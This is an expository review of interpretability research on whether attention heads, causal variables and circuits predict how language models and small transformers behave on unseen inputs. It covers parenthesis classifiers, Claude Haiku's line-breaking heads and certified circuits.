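Friedman and colleagues tested whether a description of one model holds on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Wattenberg and colleagues instead trained many models and tested whether each model's attention on familiar strings predicts which rule it will follow on unseen ones.

The researchers trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 parentheses. Half of the 200,000 training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither. The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four heads in each, and were trained with one of three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training unless they are useful. Each combination was used for 15 models, which differed in their random starting weights and the order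 of their training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same two kinds.

The researchers then gave every model 1,000 strings that had as many opening as closing parentheses but were not properly nested. The counting rule accepts all of these strings, while the nesting rule rejects them all. A model's nesting accuracy is the percentage it rejects, from 0% for pure counting to 100% for pure nesting.

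| Rule on unseen strings | Nesting accuracy | Clearest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0% | 66 models: 61 with one layer, five with three |
| First symbol | About 55% | 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay |
| Nesting | 90% or more | 28 models: 15 with two layers, 13 with three |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models cluster around distinct rules. The clusters are clearest for counting and for the first-symbol rule, which accepts a string if it begins with an opening parenthesis. The nesting cluster is looser, and only three of the 270 models rejected every unseen string. Well over half of the models fall outside the clear cases in the table. Many of these lean towards nesting but don't follow it consistently, especially those with three layers.

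Depth and weight decay had the largest influence on which rule a model followed. No one-layer model learned nesting, while only 2% of the two-layer models had a nesting accuracy below 20%. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. With all other settings fixed, changing the random starting weights or the order of the data could move nesting accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. Accuracy on familiar strings did not reveal any of these differences.

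### A rule that familiar strings do not reveal

The first-symbol rule would wrongly accept about half of the familiar strings that satisfy neither of the other rules, because about half of those strings begin with an opening parenthesis. The 18 models in this group classify more than 99% of familiar strings correctly, so they must use a better method there and rely on the first symbol only for unseen strings.

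The 55% figure follows from how Li and colleagues made those strings. In a random string with equal numbers of each symbol, the first symbol is a closing parenthesis half the time. They discarded the properly nested strings, all of which begin with an opening parenthesis, so the share that begins with a closing one rose to about 55%. A model that uses only the first symbol rejects that share.

Li and colleagues suggest that the rule comes from a vestigial circuit that forms early in training and that the model later learns to suppress on familiar strings. Two observations support this explanation. Many one-layer models seem to pass through a first-symbol phase before they settle on counting. The rule also survives to the end of training only in models without weight decay, which tends to remove parts that no longer reduce the training error. The explanation remains a hypothesis because the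 researchers inferred the circuit from this behaviour and did not locate it in the weights.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) found components of this sort more directly. The researchers trained a transformer to turn statements into questions, using data that fitted both a rule about sentence structure and a cruder rule about word order. Pruning the trained model in different ways produced one subnetwork that followed the structural rule on new sentences and another that followed the word-order rule. When the researchers added training examples that only the structural rule could explain, they no longer found the word-order subnetwork.

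An ablation study on familiar inputs could easily miss such a circuit, because removing it would not change the model's answers on those inputs. For the first-symbol models, the study's description would then omit the component that determines the answer on every unseen string.

A model can also reach high accuracy on familiar data before its rule has settled. Li and colleagues found that models that end up with the nesting rule often adopt it long after mastering the familiar strings. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), another study of question formation, describes the two rules as competing during training, and found stable behaviour on new sentences only in runs where the model fully adopted one of them.

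### Violation-detecting and sign-matching heads

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked for attention that depends on depth. They examined each head at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. A symbol is a violation if its depth is negative, as with the third symbol of `())(()`. A string with a violation cannot be properly nested, so a model that applies the nesting rule needs some way to detect one.

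A head favours violations on a given string if it pays more attention to every violation than to any other symbol. It favours non-violations if the reverse is true. The researchers call a head hierarchical if it does one or the other on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of symbol. There are two main types:

- A **violation-detecting head** favours violations.
- A **sign-matching head** favours whichever kind of symbol the string ends on. If the last symbol is a violation, the head favours violations, and otherwise it favours non-violations.

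| String | Depths | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| `()))()`, familiar | 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, −2 | The last four symbols | The last four symbols |
| `())(((`, familiar | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | The third symbol | Every symbol except the third |
| `())(()`, unseen | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | The third symbol | Every symbol except the third |

Familiar strings can distinguish the two types, because some contain a violation and end with more openings than closings. All the unseen strings end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head should always favour non-violations on them.

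Among the models with a hierarchical head on familiar strings, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads and 8% had both. The other 2% had a hierarchical head of neither type. No head in the first layer of any model was hierarchical, which may be why one-layer models never learned nesting.

### Predicting the rule from attention on familiar strings

Models with at least one head that was hierarchical on familiar strings were much more likely to follow the nesting rule on unseen ones. For the 180 models with two or three layers, Li and colleagues used the presence of such a head to predict that a model would reject more than half of the unseen strings. The prediction was right for 96% of the models with a hierarchical head. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had such a head, and the rest had no head that met the definition.

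The 96% is less impressive than it sounds because nesting was already common among these models. Every model with two layers and the strongest weight decay learned it, so always predicting nesting would have been correct for that group. It is fairer to compare models with the same depth and weight decay. In every such group with models on both sides of 50%, the median nesting accuracy of models without a hierarchical head was no higher than the lower quartile of models with one.

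Li and colleagues also tested several predictors on held-out models. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Models held out at random | All models with one combination of depth and weight decay held out |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head on familiar strings | 0.85 | 0.73 |
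| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models were chosen at random, the best predictor used their training settings and ignored their internals. But it had learned which settings produced nesting, and it was barely better than guessing on settings it had not seen. The predictors based on attention lost some accuracy on those settings but remained useful.

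The second row complicates the case for interpretation. Its five statistics include the largest attention weight and how far along the string the attention is centred, and none of them refers to depth or violations. A standard learning algorithm that used these statistics did slightly better than the test based on hierarchical heads. So attention on familiar strings contains information about the rule, but researchers can extract it without understanding what the heads track. However, the algorithm had to learn from models whose behaviour on unseen strings was already known, whereas Li and colleagues devised the head test by reasoning about what the nesting rule requires.

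### Ablating a pattern can strengthen the rule

If hierarchical heads help a model apply the nesting rule, removing their attention patterns should make it accept more of the unseen strings. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the attention weights of every head with equal weights on all earlier tokens. The heads still produced outputs, but their attention patterns no longer depended on the string.

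Removing the attention pattern lowered nesting accuracy in models with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads help to apply the rule. It raised nesting accuracy in models with sign-matching heads, even though these models were more likely than others to follow the nesting rule. The same contrast appeared, more weakly, when the researchers ablated one head at a time, and again when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

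On an unseen string, a sign-matching head directs attention away from the violations that show the string is badly nested, which could explain why it interferes. Li and colleagues guess that such heads might be side effects of learning the nesting rule, or might do something useful on familiar strings and malfunction on unseen ones. The researchers don't think these heads are vestigial, since weight decay makes them more common.

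Li and colleagues drew this contrast after sorting the heads by their behavior on unseen strings. When they instead sorted them by their behavior on familiar strings, as they did for the prediction, ablating either type tended to lower nesting accuracy. The heads used for the prediction are therefore not the same group as the heads that seem to suppress the rule. The ablation results for the heads used for the prediction fit the usual expectation that these heads, or others in the same models, support nesting.

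The two ways of sorting give different groups because heads change their behaviour between the two kinds of string:

- 77% of the heads that were hierarchical on familiar strings were still hierarchical on unseen strings.
- 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on unseen strings.
- None of the violation-detecting heads switched to favouring non-violations.

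If sign-matching heads stop being hierarchical about as often as hierarchical heads in general, only about half of them still fit their description on the unseen strings. The label assigned to a head on familiar data therefore predicted the model's rule fairly well but the head's own behavior poorly.

### Ablation results on one kind of string and the other

Replacing all the attention weights lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only about half a percentage point on average, but it had large effects on unseen strings. The two effects were weakly correlated across models, with a correlation of 0.24. An experimenter who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that the models do not need their attention patterns, and would have learned little about which models depend on them on unseen strings.

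Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on unseen ones. The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are a known example of compensation, but nobody has identified backup circuits in these classifiers.

There may be a simpler reason. On familiar strings, counting alone gives every right answer, and a head with equal attention weights can count. If it writes +1 for each opening parenthesis and −1 for each closing one, its average output over a string of n symbols is

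(number of openings − number of closings) / n

which is zero exactly when the numbers match. A model whose attention patterns have been flattened could still count in this way, and would go wrong only where the order of the symbols matters. No familiar string requires the model to check the order. Part of the weak correlation could also be statistical, because effects that are all close to zero on familiar strings leave little variation to correlate with anything.

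Li and colleagues are right that when an ablation has no effect on familiar data, this is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. Similarly, ablating a head in a language model might change nothing on ordinary text because the text seldom contains cases where only that head provides the correct answer.

### Models that turn statements into questions

The 2026 revision of the paper includes a second task, in which 79 language models turn English statements into questions. Each model has six layers, eight heads per layer and about 19 million parameters, and the models differ essentially only in their random seeds. To turn "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into a question, a model has to move an auxiliary verb to the front, giving "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?"

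All the training sentences fit two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence to the front, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the hierarchical rule correctly gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models answered perfectly on familiar sentences but differed from one another on sentences like this one.

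Li and colleagues called a head in the first three layers a main auxiliary-detecting head if, just before the question begins, it gave more than 0.2 of its attention to the main auxiliary on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had one. Of those, 76% favoured the hierarchical rule on new sentences, and they made up 85% of all the models that favoured it. These percentages imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head favoured the rule, compared with about eight of the 20 without one.

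That difference is real but smaller than it looks from the 76%, because about two thirds of all the models favoured the hierarchical rule anyway. The familiar sentences also don't fully justify the head's name, because the first auxiliary in them is always the main auxiliary. A head that attends to the first auxiliary would meet the definition just as well, even though its attention would match the linear rule. The correlation holds despite this ambiguity, and it is unclear why.

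Ablating these heads changed hierarchical accuracy on new sentences by an average of +0.2 percentage points with one method and −0.7 with another, neither distinguishable from zero, and all 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. The heads predicted the rule but did not noticeably help or hinder it. Li and colleagues therefore present the sign-matching result, where ablation strengthened the rule, as proof that such a case can exist and not as a general finding.

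### Prediction without a causal account

Li and colleagues argue that a description of a head can be valuable if it predicts what the model will do on new inputs, even if it does not pass an ablation test. They compare their method to twin studies in genetics, which use correlations across many people to study inheritance, and note that editing a single gene can mislead researchers because it disturbs unrelated processes. In their view, a model's algorithm can leave readable traces in its attention even when the model does not use those traces.

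Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that evidence of a correlation supports only claims about correlation, and that an experiment which changes a component supports only claims about the effect under the conditions tested. They say one reason findings fail on new inputs is that researchers report correlations as if they were results from such experiments.

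The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues do not claim that the heads produce the nesting rule, so they avoid the error that Joshi and colleagues describe. The parenthesis results partly support both positions. The ablations on familiar strings were causal experiments, but they provided little information about unseen strings. Joshi and colleagues would ask under what conditions any finding transfers, though, and that question applies to correlations too. The predictor based on depth, number of heads and weight decay fell from 0.95 to 0.54 when it was applied to an unfamiliar combination of settings. The predictor based on hierarchical heads held up better, but nobody tested it on a different architecture or on much larger models.

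Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The head test does well by this standard because it yields a definite prediction that results on the unseen strings could have refuted. The prediction is also about behaviour, which is usually what someone deciding whether to rely on a model wants to know about.

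Its practical weakness is that the forecast required a population of models that agree on familiar inputs and differ on unseen ones. The researchers also had to know how each model behaves on the unseen inputs to establish that models with hierarchical heads tend to follow the nesting rule. There is only one GPT-2 Small, and a developer cannot train hundreds of versions of a frontier model to see how they differ. A correlation found in small models might carry over to a large one, but relying on that is a further generalization with its own risks.

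Related work has the same requirement. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, studied 48 image classifiers. For each class of object, they compared the circuits that a classifier uses on different styles of image, and gave it a score:

score = average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

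A classifier scores highly if it recognises dogs by the same route in every style, and by a different route from the one it uses for horses. On one benchmark, ranking the classifiers by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with ranking them by accuracy on unfamiliar styles, compared with 0.58 for the best of three older measures that compare activations. The researchers also prove that the ranking becomes correct as the number of sampled styles grows, but only by assuming that a classifier with higher accuracy on unfamiliar styles always has a higher score, which they support with experiments but do not prove. The ranking can be used to predict which of several models is likely to do better, but not how any of them will classify a particular image.

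Snapshots of a model during training can also serve as a population. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) studied transformers that learn to handle longer inputs on one task by training on a related one. Across snapshots, this transfer mostly correlated with how similar the attention patterns were on the two tasks. Collecting snapshots takes less compute than training separate models, but the snapshots come from the same run, so a correlation among them may not hold in another run.

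The other requirement is a list of candidate rules. Li and colleagues looked for attention to depth because they already had the nesting rule in mind. They built their data around counting and nesting, and found the third group of models, which follow the first-symbol rule, only when they plotted the models' answers on the unseen strings. The models in this group have no hierarchical heads. The head test, applied only to familiar strings, would have correctly ruled out nesting, and anyone choosing between the two known rules would then have predicted counting. That prediction would have been wrong for all 18 models in the group, each of which rejects about 55% of the strings that counting accepts.

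Natural language allows many more possible rules, and researchers rarely know which inputs would distinguish them. Some have tried to predict a single language model's behaviour from features whose causal role has been tested. This doesn't require a population of models, but researchers still have to guess which features will matter.

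## Predicting a language model's behaviour on new inputs from its mechanisms

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, located the internal variable that a model uses to solve a task on familiar prompts, then checked whether it played the same role on altered prompts. If it did not, they predicted that the model's answer was wrong. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues used their knowledge of the line-breaking heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 to write text that they expected to make the model fail, and it did.

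### Locating the variable

Huang and colleagues start with a hypothesis, taken from earlier work, about the steps a model follows. For the Mary-and-John sentences, the hypothesis has one intermediate variable, the position of the unrepeated name. The model works out whether that name came first or second, then outputs the name in that position. (In GPT-2 Small, too, Wang and colleagues found that location mattered more than the name itself.)

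The next step is to find where the model stores this variable. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream, called a subspace, by running the model on two prompts and combining their vectors:

patched vector = part of the base vector outside the subspace + part of the source vector inside it

Suppose the base prompt is the Mary-and-John sentence, where the answer, "Mary", is the first name. In the source prompt, Tom and Anna go to the store and Tom gives the drink, so the answer, "Anna", is the second name. If the subspace holds the answer's position, the patched run should output "John", the second name in the base prompt. DAS adjusts the subspace until patched runs give the required answer as often as possible. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the main model in the study, the best location for this task was the second occurrence of the repeated name,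 in layers 9 to 12.

### From a variable to a forecast

The more successful of the two methods that Huang and colleagues propose is counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and save its answer and the part of its vector inside the subspace.
2. Copy that part into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the patched runs give the answer that the hypothesis requires. The higher the share, the more likely it is that the model's answer to the new prompt was right.

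The method assumes that if a model does a task reliably, it does so in one systematic way, and that an answer reached any other way is probably wrong. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, which can be rare, but it has to run the model many times for each prediction.

The other method, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier on vectors inside the subspace to distinguish the variable's values, here "first" and "second". The forecast is the classifier's confidence on a new prompt.

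The researchers compared both with two kinds of forecast that require no knowledge of the mechanism. One uses the probability the model gives to its own output. The other uses a linear probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe reads either the vector at the last token of the prompt or the part of the vector outside the causal subspace.

### Ten changes that should not matter

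The study covers five tasks: the name task, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, naming the country a city is in, answering MMLU multiple-choice questions, and refusing to identify passages from Harry Potter when told to. For each task, the researchers changed the prompts in two ways that kept the rule for the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy.

The study defines a distribution shift relative to the task's mechanism rather than the model's training data, which is often unavailable. A question with a different currency symbol therefore counts as out-of-distribution, even though such symbols are common in ordinary text. The changed prompts are outside the study distribution, but nobody checked how many are outside the training distribution.

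The scores in the table below use the same ranking measure as the parenthesis classifiers' scores, but here it measures how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones. Random guessing would again score 0.5. The table covers seven of the ten changes and gives the best score from each family of older methods.

| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Counterfactual simulation | Output probability | Probe on non-causal features |
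|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Prices: another currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Cities: template in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.812 |
| Cities: misleading examples | 90% → 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| MMLU: a distracting fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |
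| Harry Potter: reworded request | 97% → 92% | 0.772 | 0.739 | 0.660 |

Counterfactual simulation scored highest on eight of the ten changes. Its advantage was largest where researchers know the mechanism well. The gain was small for MMLU, where the hypothesis covers only the multiple-choice format that all the questions share.

Probes' scores on familiar prompts predicted their scores on changed prompts poorly. On the name task, the probe at the last token scored 0.822 on familiar prompts, 0.607 with Chinese names and 0.444 with a reworded template, which is worse than guessing. The probe had presumably learned signs of success specific to the familiar wording.

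The difference is clearest in the city task with misleading examples, where the prompt gives two example cities, both from one other country, before asking about a city. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy was 89%, and output probability and counterfactual simulation scored 0.933 and 0.932. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and output probability scored at most 0.739, while counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

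Finding the right subspace was not enough to get these results. Value probing reads the same subspace but scored only 0.611 with Chinese names. A probe trained on right and wrong answers read the causal variables, yet its score fell from 0.955 to 0.693 when the currency symbol changed. Copying the variable into other prompts and observing its effect was the most robust method.

Huang and colleagues also found subspaces in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. They suggest that the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. A variable can therefore be essential to the task without helping to predict errors that arise later.

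### What counts as a correct forecast

In counterfactual simulation, the required position can come from either the new prompt or the model's own answer, which affects how impressive the name result is. If it comes from the prompt, the method already uses the right answer, so there is little left to predict. If it comes from the model's answer, the method checks only that the variable and the answer agree, so a model that computed the wrong position and then correctly named the person there would pass.

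The scores also come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In use, wrong answers may be rare. If a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20% of right ones, then 80% of the answers it flags on a balanced set are wrong. But if the model is right 96% of the time, as on the longer Harry Potter passages, 1,000 answers include 40 wrong ones and 960 right ones. The detector would flag 32 of the wrong answers and 192 of the right ones, so only one flagged answer in seven would be wrong.

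The study takes all its features from the residual stream and does not identify the attention heads that wrote them. It shows that a variable still plays the same role on a changed prompt, but different heads could be producing it.

### How Haiku decides when to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues traced a mechanism to particular heads. In one of their test prompts, lines have at most 50 characters, and the unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so Haiku should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

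Haiku receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute the number of characters in a line. Several heads in the first layer do this together. Each one attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the line break therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. For example, one head attends to the line break for about four tokens, during which its output represents a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, its output represents a count of about 40, adjusted upward if the recent tokens are long and downward if they are short. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.

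Haiku represents the count as a position on a curve in the residual stream. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Replacing the count in the aluminum prompt with the average vector for another count changed whether Haiku broke the line. Removing the six dimensions strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break.

To tell whether the line is nearly full, Haiku compares the count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line breaks. The researchers call the heads that do this boundary heads. If i is the current count and k the width of an earlier line, a boundary head's QK circuit gives the highest score when

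k = i + a small offset

so the head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is a little shorter than the earlier one. The same rule works for any width. A single boundary head can't tell 5 remaining characters from 17, because its output is similar in both cases, but several heads with different offsets can do so together. Later layers combine the number of remaining characters with the length of the likely next word, and predict a line break if the word won't fit.

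### Symbols that upset the count

To find inputs that might break this mechanism, the researchers examined the counting heads on a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended instead to "@@", a delimiter in git diffs (records of changes to code). Counting from "@@" may make sense there, because the displayed line can start after it.

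This suggested that "@@" in ordinary prose would draw some of the heads' attention and disrupt the count. The researchers inserted it into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and Haiku no longer predicted the new line as it had before.

They also tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same place to test whether any odd pair would have this effect. Most had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly related to code or delimiters, disrupted it substantially. The more a pair distracted the heads, the more it tended to change the probability of a line break from 0.79 in the original prompt.

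The illusion also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two lines was shorter. Adding "@@" to one line could change the answer, whichever order the options came in. The effect depended on how much text followed the symbols. When that text alone was longer than the other line, Haiku correctly chose the other line as shorter. This fits the idea that Haiku restarts its count at "@@".

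| Claim | Made before the test? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "@@" in prose will distract the heads and disrupt the line break | Yes | Both effects occurred |
| One boundary head is not enough, so there must be others | Yes | The researchers found them |
| Other disruptive pairs come mostly from code | No | A pattern among the 180 pairs |
| Haiku misapplies a habit learned from git diffs | No | Consistent with the results, but not tested separately |

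Only the first claim predicts how the model behaves on a new kind of input. The prediction was risky, since most character pairs turned out to have little effect. But the researchers got it from looking at the heads on broader text, not from the account of how the heads count. Without those examples, they would have had no reason to choose "@@" over another pair. They also did not predict a figure for the size of the effect.

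The 180 pairs could support a stronger test. One could measure how much a new pair distracts the heads, use that to predict the probability of a line break, and check the predictions on prompts not used to find the relationship.

The account can't be used to predict Haiku's line breaks for some inputs, because the researchers did not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines. It might use the longest width, or give more weight to recent lines. These rules would lead to different line breaks in a document whose lines suddenly become narrower.

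### A repair that should have worked

Knowing a model's mechanism can also suggest how to correct its errors. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay et al., 2026) tested this on line breaking in Llama-3.1-8B, with lines of up to 300 characters. The model's line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Its representations of character count lie roughly along a helix, much as in Haiku. If the errors come from imprecision in that helix, making the helix more regular should reduce them.

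The researchers trained a small set of added weights to move the model's vectors towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct line breaks. This is good evidence that the helix matters to the task in a second model.

They got a similar result on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama seems to answer these by adding the two numbers, 6 and 4, which it represents as points on circles. On a circle with period T, the number v is at the point

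(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

so 3 and 13 share a point on the circle with period 10. Training the vectors towards ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, slightly more than the 71.9% from training on the right answers. Most of the gain came on sums within the training range, up to 24, and on the next twelve.

Todd and colleagues also tried a more direct repair, copying the improved circle positions into the original model for each prompt and leaving everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no better than when they copied values in random directions. Patching in the improved geometry also did not recover the gains from training in the line-breaking task. On the months task, copying values in the 16 directions that training had changed most did recover most of the improvement.

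Training towards the ideal shape evidently changed something else the model needed. The geometric account provided a useful training target, but it would have been wrong to predict from it that cleaner circles would be enough.

### Prediction as a standard

Lee and colleagues want researchers to judge interpretations partly by how well they predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They distinguish two meanings of "prediction". In machine learning, a prediction is whatever a model outputs. In science, it is a statement of what should happen under specified conditions, and its success or failure counts for or against the theory behind it. For example, a researcher could make a scientific prediction by using an interpretation to write test questions that a model should fail, before anyone has seen it fail.

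In one hypothetical example, a translation model is trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them might detect doctors or men. Only the first description implies that the model infers gender from profession. Both hold up however often the experiment is repeated on such data, so reproducing the finding is not enough to tell which is right. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a man who is not a doctor would distinguish them.

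Lee and colleagues concede that current methods are far from this standard and that detecting generalization failures "remains a significant challenge". They rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three criteria, and attention taken as an explanation in itself meets none. The "@@" result is compatible with that rating, because the attention pattern only suggested a hypothesis, which the researchers then tested by changing the text.

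Neighbourhood invariance, a promising approach, measures how stable a model is under small changes to its input. It has worked on unfamiliar data where other measures failed, and it does not require knowing the mechanism. As with the parenthesis classifiers, a forecast can be useful without a causal explanation. The best test of a mechanism is therefore whether knowing it improves on forecasts that take less work to produce. Huang and colleagues are unusual in making that comparison.

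A forecast that beats the alternatives may still be consistent with several mechanisms, because its success supports every explanation that implies it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites earlier evidence that many incompatible circuits can remain after researchers select for both faithfulness and small size. If "@@" disrupts the count, the heads could be restarting at the symbols, or the extra attention could only be weakening the signal from the line break. The direct comparison of two lines is evidence for a restart, but the first experiment alone is consistent with both explanations.

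### Forecasting from the original problem

Huang and colleagues had to run the model on each changed prompt before they could predict whether its answer was right. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a competition announced in July 2026, sets a harder task. Entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad-level maths problem and predict whether it will still succeed when the problem changes.

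The organisers write each problem as a template with a short program that computes the answer. For instance, a triangle problem can take new side lengths, and the program computes the new answer. If a model solves a problem but fails on most of the altered versions, its success counts as not robust. The organisers leave out unclear cases. They plan to use 180 problems and at least eight models, and to keep 30 of the problems private for the final test.

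On an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on the model's internal vectors reached at most 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty in the model's reasoning reached at most 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%. The results varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may be little better than guessing. Both methods are simple, and neither uses a known mechanism, because nobody has worked out how these models solve such problems. The low scores therefore don't rule out that knowing the mechanism would help, but they show how far this task is from one where a single variable holds the position of a name.

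### Inputs chosen because the mechanism should be active

The successful forecasts all concern inputs on which researchers had reason to expect the mechanism to operate. Huang and colleagues kept the task explicit in the changed prompts, used only prompts that gave fewer than 10% invalid responses, and excluded the remaining invalid responses from the scores. Cases where a change led the model to do some other task would therefore mostly drop out of the test. Gurnee and colleagues likewise added their symbols to text in which Haiku was already tracking line length.

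Testing a mechanism only on prompts where it is active is sensible, because other prompts can't show whether it works as described. But such a test supports only the conditional claim that if the model is doing the task in the usual way, the variable or head should behave as described. To forecast behaviour on an arbitrary input, one also needs to know whether the model is doing the task in that way. When it isn't, a head may do something else. For example, the line width head also links the parts of years and of long words, and the account of line breaking predicts neither behaviour.

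A broader test could use randomly chosen text. For each passage, researchers would use the mechanism to predict whether a head will be active and what effect it will have, then compare the predictions with the model's behaviour. Passages for which the mechanism gives no prediction would lower its coverage instead of being excluded. Neither study attempted this, so their high scores don't measure what share of a model's behaviour the mechanisms can predict.

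## Guarantees that cover every input

Successful forecasts on some new inputs don't rule out failures on others. Only a guarantee that covers a whole set of inputs can do that. The kind that needs the least computation takes about a thousand runs of the model and covers most inputs from one distribution. The strongest kind covers every possible input, but researchers have so far achieved it only for very small networks.

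### Capping most errors by sampling

Besides searching for bad cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many inputs one has to sample to put a cap on most of a circuit's errors. Suppose a researcher wants a cap on the 99th percentile, the error that only 1% of inputs exceed. The researcher draws n independent inputs, sorts the errors, and reads off a value slightly higher in the sample, at the 99.5th percentile. The probability that this value is at least as large as the true 99th percentile is

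F(⌈(p + ε) · n⌉ − 1; n, p)

Here p is 0.99, the margin ε is 0.005, and F(k; n, p) is the probability of at most k successes in n trials that each succeed with probability p. With 1,049 samples, this probability reaches 95%.

About ten of the 1,049 sampled inputs should come from the worst 1%. The method uses the sixth-largest error as the cap, which is too low only if five or fewer came from the worst 1%. That happens about one time in 20. A stricter cap on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005, takes 31,236 samples. Neither sample size depends on the size of the model or on how many inputs are possible, so the method is practical even for large models.

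But the cap leaves the worst 1% unbounded. For the indirect object circuit with free pairing, the 99th percentile of the sampled divergences was 9.25 and the largest was 14.64. Without further assumptions, no finite sample can bound the maximum, because it can miss a rare input with a larger divergence.

The cap also holds only for the distribution sampled, here sentences that a generator filled in from short lists of names, places and objects. If no input is more than ten times as likely under a new distribution as before, the share of errors above the cap can rise from 1% to at most 10%. If the old generator could never produce the new inputs, as with DoubleIO prompts, the cap does not limit the errors on them.

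### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee about the search that produces a circuit. The method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example in the dataset at random with probability q, and search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Include a component if more than a share τ of the searches select it, and exclude it if more than a share τ leave it out. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the final circuit.

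The certificate covers any change that adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log q⌋

To see why, suppose two datasets differ in r examples. With probability q^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and the search runs on the same examples for both datasets. The share of searches that select a component can therefore differ by at most 1 − q^r between the datasets. If the share is above τ on one dataset, it is above one half on the other as long as q^r is at least 1.5 − τ.

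For image classifiers, the researchers used q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which protects against a change to one image out of 50. For GPT-2 Small, they certified protection against 8 to 59 changes to a set of 100 prompts. The larger figures require q = 0.99, so each search uses an average of one of the 100 prompts.

The theorem states that the decision stays the same on the altered dataset, but its proof shows only that the majority result of the searches stays the same. Changing one image could lower the share of searches that select a component from 96% to 56%. The method would then abstain and leave the component out of the circuit.

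More importantly for generalization, the certificate guarantees nothing about how the circuit behaves on any input. A search algorithm that returned the same useless circuit for every dataset would still receive a perfect certificate.

The paper's results on unfamiliar inputs are measurements, separate from the guarantee. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, the certified circuits averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full model. However, each circuit was found for one class and tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would get all the crocodiles right. As with S2 Hacking, choosing the circuit supplies information that the full model does not have.

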